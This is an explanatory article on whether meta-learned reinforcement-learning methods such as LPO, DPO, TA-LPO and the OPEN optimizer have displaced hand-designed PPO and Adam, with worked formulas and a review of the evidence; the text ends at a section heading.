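# Meta-learned policy optimization and hand-designed PPO: what has been replaced in practice

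## What PPO and Adam do, and which parts a machine can learn instead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a person typing questions to a chatbot. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. Unlike in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, no one labels the right action in advance.

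Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is among the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms. Five researchers at OpenAI designed it by hand in 2017. Most implementations pair it with Adam, a general-purpose optimizer that two other researchers designed in 2014. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) argued for automating such design work, because people had needed years of manual research to find the existing update rules, and an automated search might find rules that make learning more efficient or suit a particular environment better.

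### From reward to advantage

An agent's policy is the function, usually a neural network, that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to achieve a high return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

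The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward under its current policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a position in a game is worth 10 points on average, and jumping left from it is worth 12, then jumping left has an advantage of 2. A policy-gradient algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that weighting actions by the raw return of the whole episode instead would give each action credit even for rewards that arrived before it, and would make the learning signal very noisy.

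Nobody knows the true value function, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The advantage estimate combines the rewards the agent received with the critic's predictions. Giving more weight to the predictions makes the estimate less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

### How PPO limits each update

Experience is expensive to collect, so it would be useful to take several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing so with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy destructively. Their remedy acts on the probability ratio r: the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's probability of it. At the start of every update r equals 1. PPO then maximises the average, over the batch, of

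min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" forces r into the band between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The usual illustration sets ε, the clip width, to 0.2.

If an action has A = 1 and earlier steps on the same batch have made it 1.5 times as likely as before, then r = 1.5. The first term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the objective is 1.2. It would also be 1.2 at r = 1.4 or r = 1.6, so the slope is zero and this sample contributes nothing to the gradient. Clipping removes the gain from moving the ratio further outside the band, but the ratio can still move there because other samples change the same network.

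Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. If r is still 1.5 but A = −1, a bad action has become more likely. The unclipped term is then −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, which has a nonzero slope, so the update pushes the action's probability back down.

The rest of the algorithm is a cycle. The agent runs its policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once, and estimates the advantages. It then trains on that batch several times, in small portions, before collecting a new batch with the updated policy. The complete objective can include the critic's squared error and a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring.

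Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result on each task as 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, which was negative because of one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version that used a penalty instead scored 0.74. Clipping with ε = 0.3 scored only 0.70, so raising ε by 0.1 lowered the score more than replacing clipping with the best penalty did. When a new algorithm beats PPO by a modest margin, the difference may therefore come from PPO's settings.

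The same objective has a second form that matters for automated search. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, wrote it as the plain objective r·A minus a drift function, a term that penalises moving away from the old policy. PPO's drift function is

max( 0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))·A )

In the example above, the drift function equals 0.3, and 1.5 − 0.3 gives the same 1.2. PPO's drift function is one of infinitely many, and a computer can look for a better one.

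### Adam, and why reinforcement learning strains it

Differentiating PPO's objective gives a gradient, which for each parameter indicates the direction and steepness of improvement. Adam decides how far to move:

θ ← θ − α · m / (√v + c)

α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam rescales them early in training. The update has a minus sign because Adam minimises, and implementations give it PPO's objective with the sign reversed. Dividing by √v makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's scale, so if every gradient were 100 times larger, the step would still be roughly α or less. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) suggests α = 0.001, with decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v. With these rates, m mostly reflects the last ten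 or so steps, and v the last thousand or so.

In supervised learning, the data usually stay fixed. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, so each change of policy changes which states it visits and what returns it can expect from them, and the objective shifts during optimization. Kingma and Ba presented Adam as suitable for shifting objectives, and its moving averages gradually discount old gradients. However, they do so at different rates, which is a problem when the objective shifts.

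*Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) calculates what happens when gradients suddenly become much larger after a long stable stretch. On the first step, m absorbs 10% of the new gradient and v absorbs 0.1% of its square. Adam divides m by the square root of v, which is about 3.2% of the gradient, so the step is √10, or about 3.2, times its intended size. With the default settings and a very large jump, the paper's formula shows the step growing to about 6.6 times its intended size by the twelfth step, then slowly shrinking. PPO commonly takes about 16 steps on a batch, so the overshoot can last for most of the batch. Resetting Adam's step counter at every new batch, a one-line change, improved PPO on Atari games and on the survival game Craftax-Classic. A learned optimizer ought to beat Adam with this simple fix as well as standard Adam.

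In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, and measured how well the running average m lined up with the next gradient. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the match was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007, so the average carried almost no information about where to go next. They read this as a sign of the shifting objective, although very noisy gradients could produce the same number. They then dropped both averages and used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along the current gradient and needed a much larger learning rate. On six mathematics and science benchmarks with the longer answer limit, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0 with SGD and 69.5 with AdamW. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 with SGD and 58.2 with AdamW. In this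 setting, an older and simpler method may be able to replace Adam, with no search involved.

Plasticity loss is a slower kind of damage, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new things. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), a PPO agent rotated through four miniature Atari games for 20 cycles, and its ability to learn faded. In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024), Goldie, Lu and colleagues list plasticity loss, shifting objectives and the need to explore as the difficulties that an optimizer for reinforcement learning should handle. People have found partial remedies for each by hand, and Goldie, Lu and colleagues bet that a search could combine and improve on them.

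### Training the rule that trains the agent

Meta-training puts a second loop around ordinary training. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives the standard names: in the inner loop an agent learns a policy, and in the outer loop a search improves the algorithm by which the agent learns. Write φ for the adjustable numbers inside that algorithm. The outer loop then tries to maximise

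F(φ) = the expected return of an agent after training with rule φ

The agents are disposable. Each inner run starts with a fresh θ, and what the search keeps is φ. Once it ends, anyone can freeze φ and use the rule to train an agent on a new task, much as they would use PPO. (Some methods adjust φ during the life of a single agent instead, and then there may be no reusable rule at the end.)

Two engines usually drive the outer loop. Evolution strategies treat the inner loop as a black box. The search adds random noise to φ many times over, trains an agent with each altered rule, and compares final returns. It then moves φ toward the noise that did well, using the estimate

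gradient of F ≈ (1 / nσ) · Σ F(φ + σzᵢ)·zᵢ

where each zᵢ is one of n random directions and σ sets the size of the disturbance. In practice researchers often try each direction both ways. If adding z leads to a final return of 110 and subtracting it leads to 90, φ moves toward z. Every evaluation of F costs a training run, which long made the approach impractical for reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues got around this by running both the simulated environments and the learning agents in parallel on accelerator chips, at a rate of hundreds of trained agents per minute.

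Meta-gradients open the black box. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) states the underlying fact: most common update rules are differentiable, so the effect of a whole sequence of updates is differentiable too. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned this into a procedure. Update the agent from θ to θ′ on one stretch of experience, measure its performance J on the next stretch, and apply the chain rule:

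dJ/dφ = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dφ)

The second factor measures how the rule changed the agent, and the first measures how that change affected performance. In the Atari experiments, φ was only the discount factor and one related setting. The 2020 work used the weights of a neural network as φ, which turned a method for tuning settings into a method for discovering objectives.

Differentiating through thousands of updates takes too much memory, and the gradients tend to vanish or explode, so researchers usually differentiate through only a few. This biases the search against rules whose benefits appear only late in training, as may happen with a rule that makes an agent explore. Evolution strategies can avoid this bias by scoring the finished agent, but *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that their estimates are noisier and require more samples. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement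 Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which evolution often found the better algorithm. It also points out that few papers had compared search methods directly, since most compared the algorithm they discovered only with hand-designed ones.

### What researchers have handed to the machine

The drift function is the smallest piece that a machine can learn instead. Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's with a small neural network that takes in r and A, and called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). They then wrote a closed-form imitation of LPO, called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). The rest of PPO remains hand-designed.

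OPEN, a method by Goldie, Lu and colleagues, replaces the Adam optimizer with a learned network. PPO still supplies the gradient, and the network turns it into a parameter change. The network also receives information that Adam doesn't, such as how far training has progressed and which neurons have become inactive.

A more ambitious line of work replaces the whole update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, which learns both how to change the policy and what the agent should predict about the future, so people no longer choose the value function. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed A2C, a simpler hand-designed algorithm than PPO, on most of the environments used in meta-training. A variant that kept ordinary value functions did much worse, so learning what to predict seems to have mattered most.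 Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), has the same aim.

The most recent approach is to search over the algorithm's source code. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite up to five components of a working program, among them the policy objective and the critic's loss, and kept the versions that trained better agents. A person can read the resulting code, whereas a learned network has to be reverse-engineered. The search can also change several parts of the algorithm at once, within the interfaces its designers set.

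### Three tests of displacement

A discovered algorithm can finish above PPO on a chart without having displaced it. A first test is whether it still wins when researchers tune both equally. In RLDISCOVER, Li and colleagues evolved new versions of Soft Actor-Critic, another hand-designed algorithm, on nine locomotion tasks, and the gain depended heavily on the implementation they started from. The median gain over the starting point was 20% when they began with their own implementation, but 2.6% when they began with stronger open-source ones. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the program evolved from the weaker start reached a return of about 9,050, while the open-source version scored about 11,000 before any evolution. The choice of measure can matter as much as the tuning. When Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two tuned rivals on 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 games on average reward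 over all of training, but only 19 on reward at the end, against 28 for its rival ACER.

A second test is whether the method works where people use PPO, including simulated robots, games and language models, for which PPO became the standard way to train on human preferences. Learned algorithms often transfer poorly to environments unlike those they came from, so a win on the meta-training environments is weak evidence, and a win on held-out ones is better evidence. Language models are especially hard because repeating their training thousands of times inside an outer loop would take far too much compute. A rule meant for them will probably have to be learned on much smaller tasks and still work when applied to language models.

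The last test is whether the method appears in the software libraries practitioners rely on and in the training runs of people who could have chosen PPO. An algorithm may pass the other tests and fail this one because it is awkward to install or because nobody maintains it. PPO can also lose ground to other hand-designed methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a hand-designed variant of PPO, has replaced it in much of the training of language models to reason. Its spread is evidence about PPO's weaknesses but not about how well automated discovery works.

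## Learned drift functions: LPO and DPO against PPO

Changing only the drift function allows a fairly clean comparison with PPO. The critic, optimizer, batch sizes and method of collecting experience stay the same, so a difference in score should come from the drift function. A theory of which drift functions are sound also narrows the search.

### The two conditions on a drift function

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, gave a template that covers PPO and many other policy optimization algorithms. Each update picks the candidate policy π that maximises

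E[ A(s, a) ] − E[ D(π | s) ]

The first term is the average advantage of the actions the candidate would take, with advantages measured against the old policy. D is the drift function, which charges the candidate for moving away from the old policy in state s. The template also lets a designer restrict the candidates to a neighbourhood of the old policy and choose which states to average over, but LPO and DPO leave those choices as PPO has them. A drift function must meet two conditions:

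1. It is never negative, and it equals zero when the candidate is the old policy.
2. Its gradient is zero at the old policy, so a very small move costs almost nothing.

Kuba and colleagues proved that, for any drift function that meets both conditions, the expected return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best achievable return. In outline, the old policy itself scores exactly zero as a candidate, because it has no average advantage over itself and its drift is zero. The chosen candidate must score at least zero, so its average advantage is at least as large as its penalty, which is never negative. The return therefore can't fall. The second condition prevents the updates from stopping at a policy that could be improved. If a better policy exists, a small step toward it raises the average advantage roughly in proportion to the step, while the penalty is still almost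 flat, so keeping the old policy can't be the best choice.

PPO's clipping fits the template after a little algebra. Add r·A to the clipped objective and subtract it again:

r·A − [ r·A − min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

The bracket simplifies to max( 0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))·A ), which is PPO's drift function. The maximum keeps it nonnegative. When r is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, it equals its clipped value, so the drift is zero and flat around r = 1. Both conditions therefore hold.

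This gave PPO a justification it had lacked. People had usually explained it as an approximation to trust-region methods, which put a firm limit on how far each update can move the policy, but experiments had shown that PPO often exceeds such limits. However, the guarantee is little help in choosing the best drift function. It assumes that every update finds the exact maximum using the true advantages, whereas PPO takes a few gradient steps using estimates. A drift of zero everywhere also meets both conditions, yet it turns the template into classical policy iteration, which tends to be unstable with neural networks. Kuba and colleagues checked the theory on a one-step game with five actions, a row of five states and a 5 × 5 grid, with a single run of each algorithm. All the drifts they tried, including the zero drift, reached the optimal return.

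They also argued that the theory explains why one early variant of PPO did badly. That variant replaced clipping with a penalty whose weight jumps up or down after each update, and because of these jumps the penalty does not qualify as a drift. But in the original PPO tests, the best penalty version finished not far behind clipping. The theory defines a large space of admissible algorithms, and experiments are still needed to find the ones that perform well.

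### LPO: a small network on top of PPO

Lu and colleagues explored this space with a neural network that receives eight numbers for each action in the batch:

1 − r, (1 − r)², (1 − r)·A, (1 − r)²·A

log r, (log r)², (log r)·A, (log r)²·A

Lu and colleagues first normalised the advantages within each batch, so A = 1 means roughly one standard deviation better than average. *DPO Rebuttal*, an undated draft of the team's replies to the paper's reviewers, explains that they used only r and A because both exist in every environment, while the raw state differs from one to the next. A drift function built on r and A can therefore move to a new task without modification. The exact choice of inputs seems to matter little, since the team got similar performance in shorter searches with other combinations.

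All eight inputs equal zero when r = 1. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and no bias terms, the constants that a network normally adds at each layer, so zero inputs produce a zero output. The full drift function is

f = max( 0, network output − 0.000001 + PPO's drift )

Subtracting one millionth ensures that the function meets the second condition. Very close to r = 1, the network's output is below one millionth and PPO's drift is zero, so the sum is negative after the subtraction. The maximum is therefore zero, and the function is flat there.

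Because the formula includes PPO's drift, the search starts close to PPO. Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies, testing 32 variants of the network at a time and scoring each by its agent's final return. Every agent trained on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to run in the Brax physics simulator. The search ran for about 700 rounds over two days on four graphics cards.

The design also tests whether PPO's drift is already the best one for Ant, since the network could keep that drift by learning to output zero. The network learned a different drift, and the returns improved.

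### DPO: the network as a two-line formula

The trained network is hard to read directly, so Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of its objective for many combinations of r and A. They picked out the two patterns that seemed to matter and wrote a formula to reproduce them. The result is DPO, whose drift function has one branch for good actions and another for bad ones:

A ≥ 0: max( 0, (r − 1)·A − α·tanh( (r − 1)·A / α ) ), with α = 2

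A < 0: max( 0, log(r)·A − β·tanh( log(r)·A / β ) ), with β = 0.6

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the two parts of each branch nearly cancel for a small move. If x stands for (r − 1)·A or log(r)·A, the penalty is then about x³/(3α²) or x³/(3β²), which is flat at x = 0 as the second condition requires. Since (α/β)² = (2/0.6)² is about 11, the penalty for a small cut in a bad action's probability is roughly 11 times the penalty for an equally small increase in a good action's.

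What drives learning is the slope of the whole objective, r·A minus the drift. A positive slope pushes the action's probability up and a negative slope pushes it down. With PPO's ε at 0.2, the slopes compare as follows:

| Action | r | PPO's slope | DPO's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (A = 1) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good (A = 1) | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good (A = 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Good (A = 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
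| Good (A = 1) | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 1.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| Bad (A = −1) | 0.3 | 0 | +2.10 |

The two algorithms behave identically when the probability has moved the wrong way, so that a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely. They differ once it has moved far in the right direction.

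Take a good action that has become 1.5 times as likely. PPO stops pushing at r = 1.2. DPO's slope is

A·( 1 − tanh²( (r − 1)·A / 2 ) )

which is 1 − tanh²(0.25), or about 0.94. DPO keeps pushing almost at full strength, and the push fades gradually as r grows. It fades faster for larger advantages. At r = 2, an action with A = 3 gets a slope of only 0.54, less than the 0.79 for an action with A = 1. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism and suggest a reason for it: the most extreme advantages may be errors by the critic.

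For a bad action whose probability has halved, PPO's slope is again 0. DPO's is

A − (A / r)·tanh²( log(r)·A / 0.6 )

At r = 0.5 and A = −1, the squared tanh is about 0.67. Dividing by r doubles it to 1.34, and adding A gives +0.34, so the update now pushes the bad action's probability back up. The logarithm causes this reversal by making the penalty steeper as r shrinks, until the penalty outweighs the gain from avoiding the action.

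At A = −1, the reversal starts near r = 0.56. If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time, DPO begins to restore its probability once the new policy has cut it to about 11%. The threshold rises as A becomes more negative, from about 0.41 at A = −0.5 to about 0.70 at A = −2. In plots of LPO, Lu and colleagues saw the reversal begin at roughly 1 − ε, the lower edge of PPO's band. DPO's formula therefore allows a larger cut for moderately bad actions than their description suggests.

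Researchers call this reversal rollback. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and Tan, 2020), which Lu and colleagues cite, had already explored it by hand. The search contributed the combination of rollback for bad actions and a soft, fading limit for good ones, whereas PPO's clipping treats the two cases symmetrically. People then did much of the work of turning the network into DPO. For example, LPO's slopes also had sharp spikes near r = 1. Lu and colleagues tried adding these to the formula, saw no improvement, and left them out as probable artifacts of the network.

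### More varied behaviour

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and it falls as the policy explores less and settles on particular actions. In 10 training runs on Ant, entropy fell over time under all three algorithms, but it stayed significantly higher under LPO and DPO than under PPO.

Rollback is a natural explanation because it limits how far one batch of experience can suppress an action. The effect came from the drift function alone, without the bonus for randomness that PPO can include, and nobody had designed the search to produce it.

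The limit applies to each batch, because r starts again at 1. Five successive batches that each cut an action's probability to 0.56 of its previous value would take it from 20% to about 1%. Rollback therefore slows the loss of variety without stopping it, which fits the gradual decline in the measurements. It is less clear whether the extra entropy caused the higher returns, because the two appeared together on the one task used in the search, and other features of the rule could have produced the gain.

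### The results in Brax and MinAtar

Lu and colleagues ran PPO, LPO and DPO 10 times on each of a set of Brax tasks. All three algorithms kept Brax's PPO settings for each task, such as the number of passes over a batch and the total length of training. They also all normalised their advantages because this helped PPO on most tasks, although Brax's own PPO did not do so. LPO and DPO outperformed PPO on most tasks, and their results varied less between runs. DPO matched LPO, so its two-line formula seems to have kept nearly everything useful in LPO's network.

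The search that produced LPO used only Ant. According to *DPO Rebuttal*, seven of the eight tasks in the submitted paper were not used in the search, and several had settings different from Ant's. The 10 runs repeat the training of agents but not the search, so they don't measure how much LPO's performance depends on luck in the search. Lu and colleagues say that separate searches on other Brax tasks generally produced drift functions of a similar shape, which offers some reassurance.

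MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, was a more distant test because its agents choose among a handful of button presses, whereas a Brax agent sets continuous forces on a robot's joints. Here Lu and colleagues tuned PPO themselves and gave LPO and DPO the same settings, again with 10 runs each. They reported that LPO and DPO both did better than PPO.

Reusing PPO's settings favours PPO. When a reviewer asked how a tuned DPO would compare with a tuned PPO, the draft reply was that nobody had tuned DPO, and that tuning would presumably widen its lead. Even α and β were left untuned, because the team had fixed them to imitate LPO and did not treat them as settings. This defence is reasonable, but Brax's settings came from a PPO without advantage normalisation, so they may not suit the modified version used as the baseline. The clip width is a more serious concern. DPO barely restrains good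 actions until well past r = 1.5, so for those actions it behaves much like PPO with a far larger ε. Testing a PPO with separate, tuned limits for good and bad actions would show how much of the gain requires a new formula.

Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment that makes it clearer how much LPO's search owed to PPO. They trained another drift network, LPO-Zero, without adding PPO's drift to it as they had for LPO. This search was much larger than LPO's, covering four or five Brax tasks (the paper's main text and appendix disagree) and running on 350 accelerator chips. LPO-Zero rediscovered something like clipping, but only for bad actions, and it scored far below LPO. Its performance was still rising when the search stopped, so more computation might have closed some of the gap.

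### A rule fitted to one codebase

The main weakness, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search may have overfitted to details of one implementation. Many design choices in Brax's PPO reduce wall-clock training time at the expense of sample efficiency. The held-out Brax tasks change the robot and some of the settings but use the same underlying code.

In an informal trial requested by a reviewer, the team rewrote DPO in PyTorch and ran it in MuJoCo, another physics simulator. According to *DPO Rebuttal*, it "did not work that well (at least with PPO hyperparameters)". The team thought LPO had probably learned a rule suited to its own implementation and testing framework, and pointed out that Brax's PPO also works poorly in MuJoCo. They added that more tuning might help.

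This is weak evidence because it is a single trial from a draft, with no numbers. But DPO had won in Brax in the same way, using settings chosen for PPO, and this stopped working when the simulator and code changed. Someone who wants to swap DPO's two lines into a working PPO program is in much the same position as the team in that trial.

Lu and colleagues were more hopeful in a later entry for a prize competition, writing that DPO or a variant "could plausibly become the next widely-used standard Deep RL algorithm". They also stressed that Brax's tasks closely resemble the MuJoCo tasks on which PPO had established its reputation. If so, the implementation is a likelier cause of the poor MuJoCo result than the tasks.

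### A drift function that changes during training

LPO applies the same rule throughout training. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, lets the rule depend on how much training is left. It adds a second copy of each of LPO's eight inputs, multiplied by n/N, the fraction of training completed. All 16 inputs are zero at r = 1, so the network still produces a valid drift function. The researchers ran the search on a single MinAtar game, Space Invaders, and called the result TA-LPO.

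Early in training, TA-LPO resembles LPO. It rolls back large decreases in the probability of bad actions, doesn't clip increases for good ones, and on the whole encourages entropy, so the agent explores. By the end, it rolls back large increases for good actions, no longer restrains decreases for bad ones, and discourages entropy, so the agent commits to the actions it favors.

Jackson and colleagues report that TA-LPO significantly outperformed both LPO and PPO on a wide range of MinAtar and Brax tasks. It often overtook PPO only near the end of training, which suggests that PPO had converged too early. The evidence is weaker than for LPO because the study used three runs per task, compared with 10 in the earlier LPO study. At least one training setting also differed between the methods (8.0 for LPO and 0.5 for PPO), so the drift function may not explain the whole gap. A PPO whose clip width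 shrinks over time would be a stronger baseline than standard PPO, and Farsang and Szegletes had proposed a hand-designed version in 2021.

The same study also gives direct evidence that meta-gradients are short-sighted, as theory predicts. Jackson and colleagues added the same kind of information about time to Learned Policy Gradient, the 2020 rule that replaces the whole update. When they trained it with evolution strategies, which evaluate the agent at the end of training, the rule learned to keep exploring for longer when it had more time. When they trained it with meta-gradients, which are computed over only a few updates, it earned lower returns and did not consistently adjust to the length of training.

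### Later tests

There seems to be no published comparison of DPO with a well-tuned PPO by a group unconnected with DPO's designers. The closest is a 2025 comparison of search methods by Goldie and colleagues, which shares a senior author, Jakob Foerster, with the original DPO paper. Goldie and colleagues repeated the search for LPO twice, once on Ant and once on four MinAtar games, and tested the results on Brax, MinAtar, a pole-balancing task and Craftax-Classic, with 16 runs per environment. They aimed to compare ways of finding a drift function, so the study doesn't settle whether LPO beats PPO.

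Goldie and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose new drift functions as short programs, starting from PPO's. These did significantly worse than the evolved networks on the training tasks but best of all on unfamiliar ones. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the programs stayed close to PPO, which works on many tasks. The result suggests that part of LPO's advantage on its own training task comes from fitting that task closely. The researchers also used software to convert the evolved networks into formulas. These performed about as well as the networks, but they are full of constants and harder to understand than DPO, which people designed to be readable.

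The language model's two winning programs are short enough to check by hand. The one from the Ant search leaves small moves free and then charges a penalty that grows with the square of the excess:

A > 0 and log r > ε: |A|·(log r − ε)²

A < 0 and log r < −ε: |A|·(−ε − log r)²

With ε = 0.2, a good action at r = 1.5 has a slope of about 0.73, and a bad one at r = 0.5 has a slope of about +0.97. The push reverses only for bad actions, near r = 0.61, which is close to DPO's 0.56. The overall shape is also the same. A different search method found the same asymmetry on the same task, although o3-mini's training data may have included the DPO paper.

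The program from the MinAtar search has the opposite shape. Writing x for log(r)/ε, its penalty is

max( 0, A·( x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2) ) )

The part that multiplies A is never negative, so for a bad action the penalty is zero and the program doesn't limit how far the action's probability can be cut. For a good action the slope reverses near r = 1.19 and reaches about −3.5 at r = 1.5, where DPO still pushes r upward. Goldie and colleagues describe the two programs as very similar, and both do look like small edits of PPO. They would have opposite effects in use, yet each generalised better than the network evolved on the same tasks. TA-LPO passes through both shapes in a single training run. The asymmetry behind DPO's formula therefore probably suits some tasks and some stages of training, rather than being a general improvement on PPO's symmetrical clipping.

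*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It uses evolution strategies to learn the term that restrains policy updates in GRPO, a PPO variant commonly used to train models to reason, and compares the learned term with a randomly initialised one on accuracy and compute use. This control is useful for all work on learned drift functions, because if a random network did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from using a different penalty rather than from searching for it.

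## Learned optimizers in place of Adam

OPEN, which Goldie and colleagues published in 2024, is the clearest example of a learned optimizer to study. It replaces Adam, which LPO and DPO still use, and keeps PPO's objective. Its inputs and outputs are designed to account for plasticity loss, exploration and shifting objectives.

### How OPEN computes a parameter change

Adam works from a gradient and two running averages. OPEN's network receives 19 numbers for each parameter of the agent:

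| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The gradient, as its sign and the logarithm of its size | 2 |
| Six running averages of the gradient, with decay rates from 0.1 to 0.9999, in the same form | 12 |
| The parameter's current value | 1 |
| The fraction of training completed | 1 |
| The fraction of the passes over the current batch completed | 1 |
| The dormancy of the neuron that the parameter feeds | 1 |
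| The depth of the parameter's layer in the agent's network | 1 |

The logarithms let the network distinguish between very small gradients. Dormancy is a neuron's average output size divided by the average for its layer. A neuron with a dormancy of zero contributes nothing and tends to stay inactive, which is one form of plasticity loss.

The calculation has four steps:

1. A gated recurrent unit, a small network with memory, combines the 19 inputs with eight numbers that it has stored for this parameter. Two further layers then produce three outputs, a, b and δ.
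2. The first two outputs give a provisional change, u = 0.001 · a · exp(0.001 · b).
3. If the parameter belongs to the policy network, OPEN adds 0.001 · δ · z, where z is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The critic gets no noise because it has no need to explore.
4. OPEN subtracts the average of u over all parameters, then subtracts the result from the parameter.

For example, if a = 2, b = 0, δ = 1 and z = −0.5, then u is 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015 before the last step. That step stops the parameters from growing until the calculation breaks down, which had been a problem in tasks with continuous actions.

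Goldie and colleagues included the exponential so that the update could span many orders of magnitude without large network outputs. But with their scaling factor of 0.001, b would have to reach about 2,300 to make the step ten times larger, so a probably accounts for most of the variation in step size.

The random term is the least conventional part. Because δ is an output of the network, meta-training determines how much noise the optimizer adds, to which parameters and when. The noise stays in the parameters, so it can also reactivate a neuron that receives no gradient.

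The network has about a thousand weights and applies them separately to every parameter, so it can train agents of any size. OPEN needs more memory than Adam because it stores 14 numbers for each parameter (six averages and eight memory values), while Adam stores two. The extra memory hardly matters for a small game-playing agent, but it would for a language model with billions of parameters.

### Meta-training and the role of each input

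Goldie and colleagues trained the network with evolution strategies. In each run, they ranked 64 variants (32 for Ant) by their agents' final returns, and repeated this for several hundred rounds. They gave no separate reward for exploration or for keeping neurons active, so training favored using the extra inputs only where this raised the final return.

They then removed one component at a time, meta-trained 17 optimizers for each version on a shortened form of the game Breakout, and tested each optimizer 64 times. Removing any component lowered returns, and removing dormancy lowered them drastically. This is the paper's most reliable evidence, because most of its other results come from a single meta-training run per setting.

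The learned noise helped in Deep Sea, a task in which the agent pays a small penalty for each move to the right and earns a large reward only if it moves right every time. The plain version of OPEN struggled with this task. When the policy and critic had separate optimizers, OPEN did better with learned noise than without it in large environments, including ones larger than any in meta-training. It did slightly worse with noise in small environments, perhaps because it kept exploring after it had found the reward.

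### Results on the training tasks

In the first test, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained a separate OPEN for each of five tasks and tested it on the same task, with 16 runs each. The tasks were Ant and four MinAtar games (Asterix, Breakout, Freeway and Space Invaders). They compared OPEN with Adam, RMSProp (an older hand-designed optimizer that also scales steps by recent gradient sizes), the earlier machine-discovered optimizers Lion and VeLO, and two learned optimizers that they meta-trained themselves. OPEN significantly outperformed all of them in Asterix, Breakout and Freeway. It roughly tied with Lion in Space Invaders and with the hand-designed optimizers in Ant.

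Lion's simple update resembles Adam's but keeps only the sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount. An evolutionary search over programs found Lion using supervised tasks, but Goldie and colleagues think its simplicity helps it carry over to reinforcement learning better than most learned optimizers. Lion also ran slightly faster than Adam.

The second test used a single OPEN optimizer for all four MinAtar games, while the hand-designed optimizers were tuned for each game. Of OPEN, Lion, RMSProp and VeLO, only OPEN had a higher combined score than Adam. Its lead came mainly from Asterix, where it scored about twice as much as Adam, and to a lesser extent from Breakout. It scored slightly less than Adam in Freeway and Space Invaders. The combined score divides each game's return by Adam's and averages the results, so an optimizer that doubles Adam's score in one game can score a third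 less than Adam in each of the other three and still match it overall. Meta-training used the same measure, so the search favored gains in games where Adam was easy to beat.

All these comparisons used the same amount of experience for each optimizer, but OPEN took longer to process it. Training on Breakout took 87 seconds with OPEN and 53 with Adam, and training on Ant took 453 seconds with OPEN and 333 with Adam.

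### How well Adam was tuned

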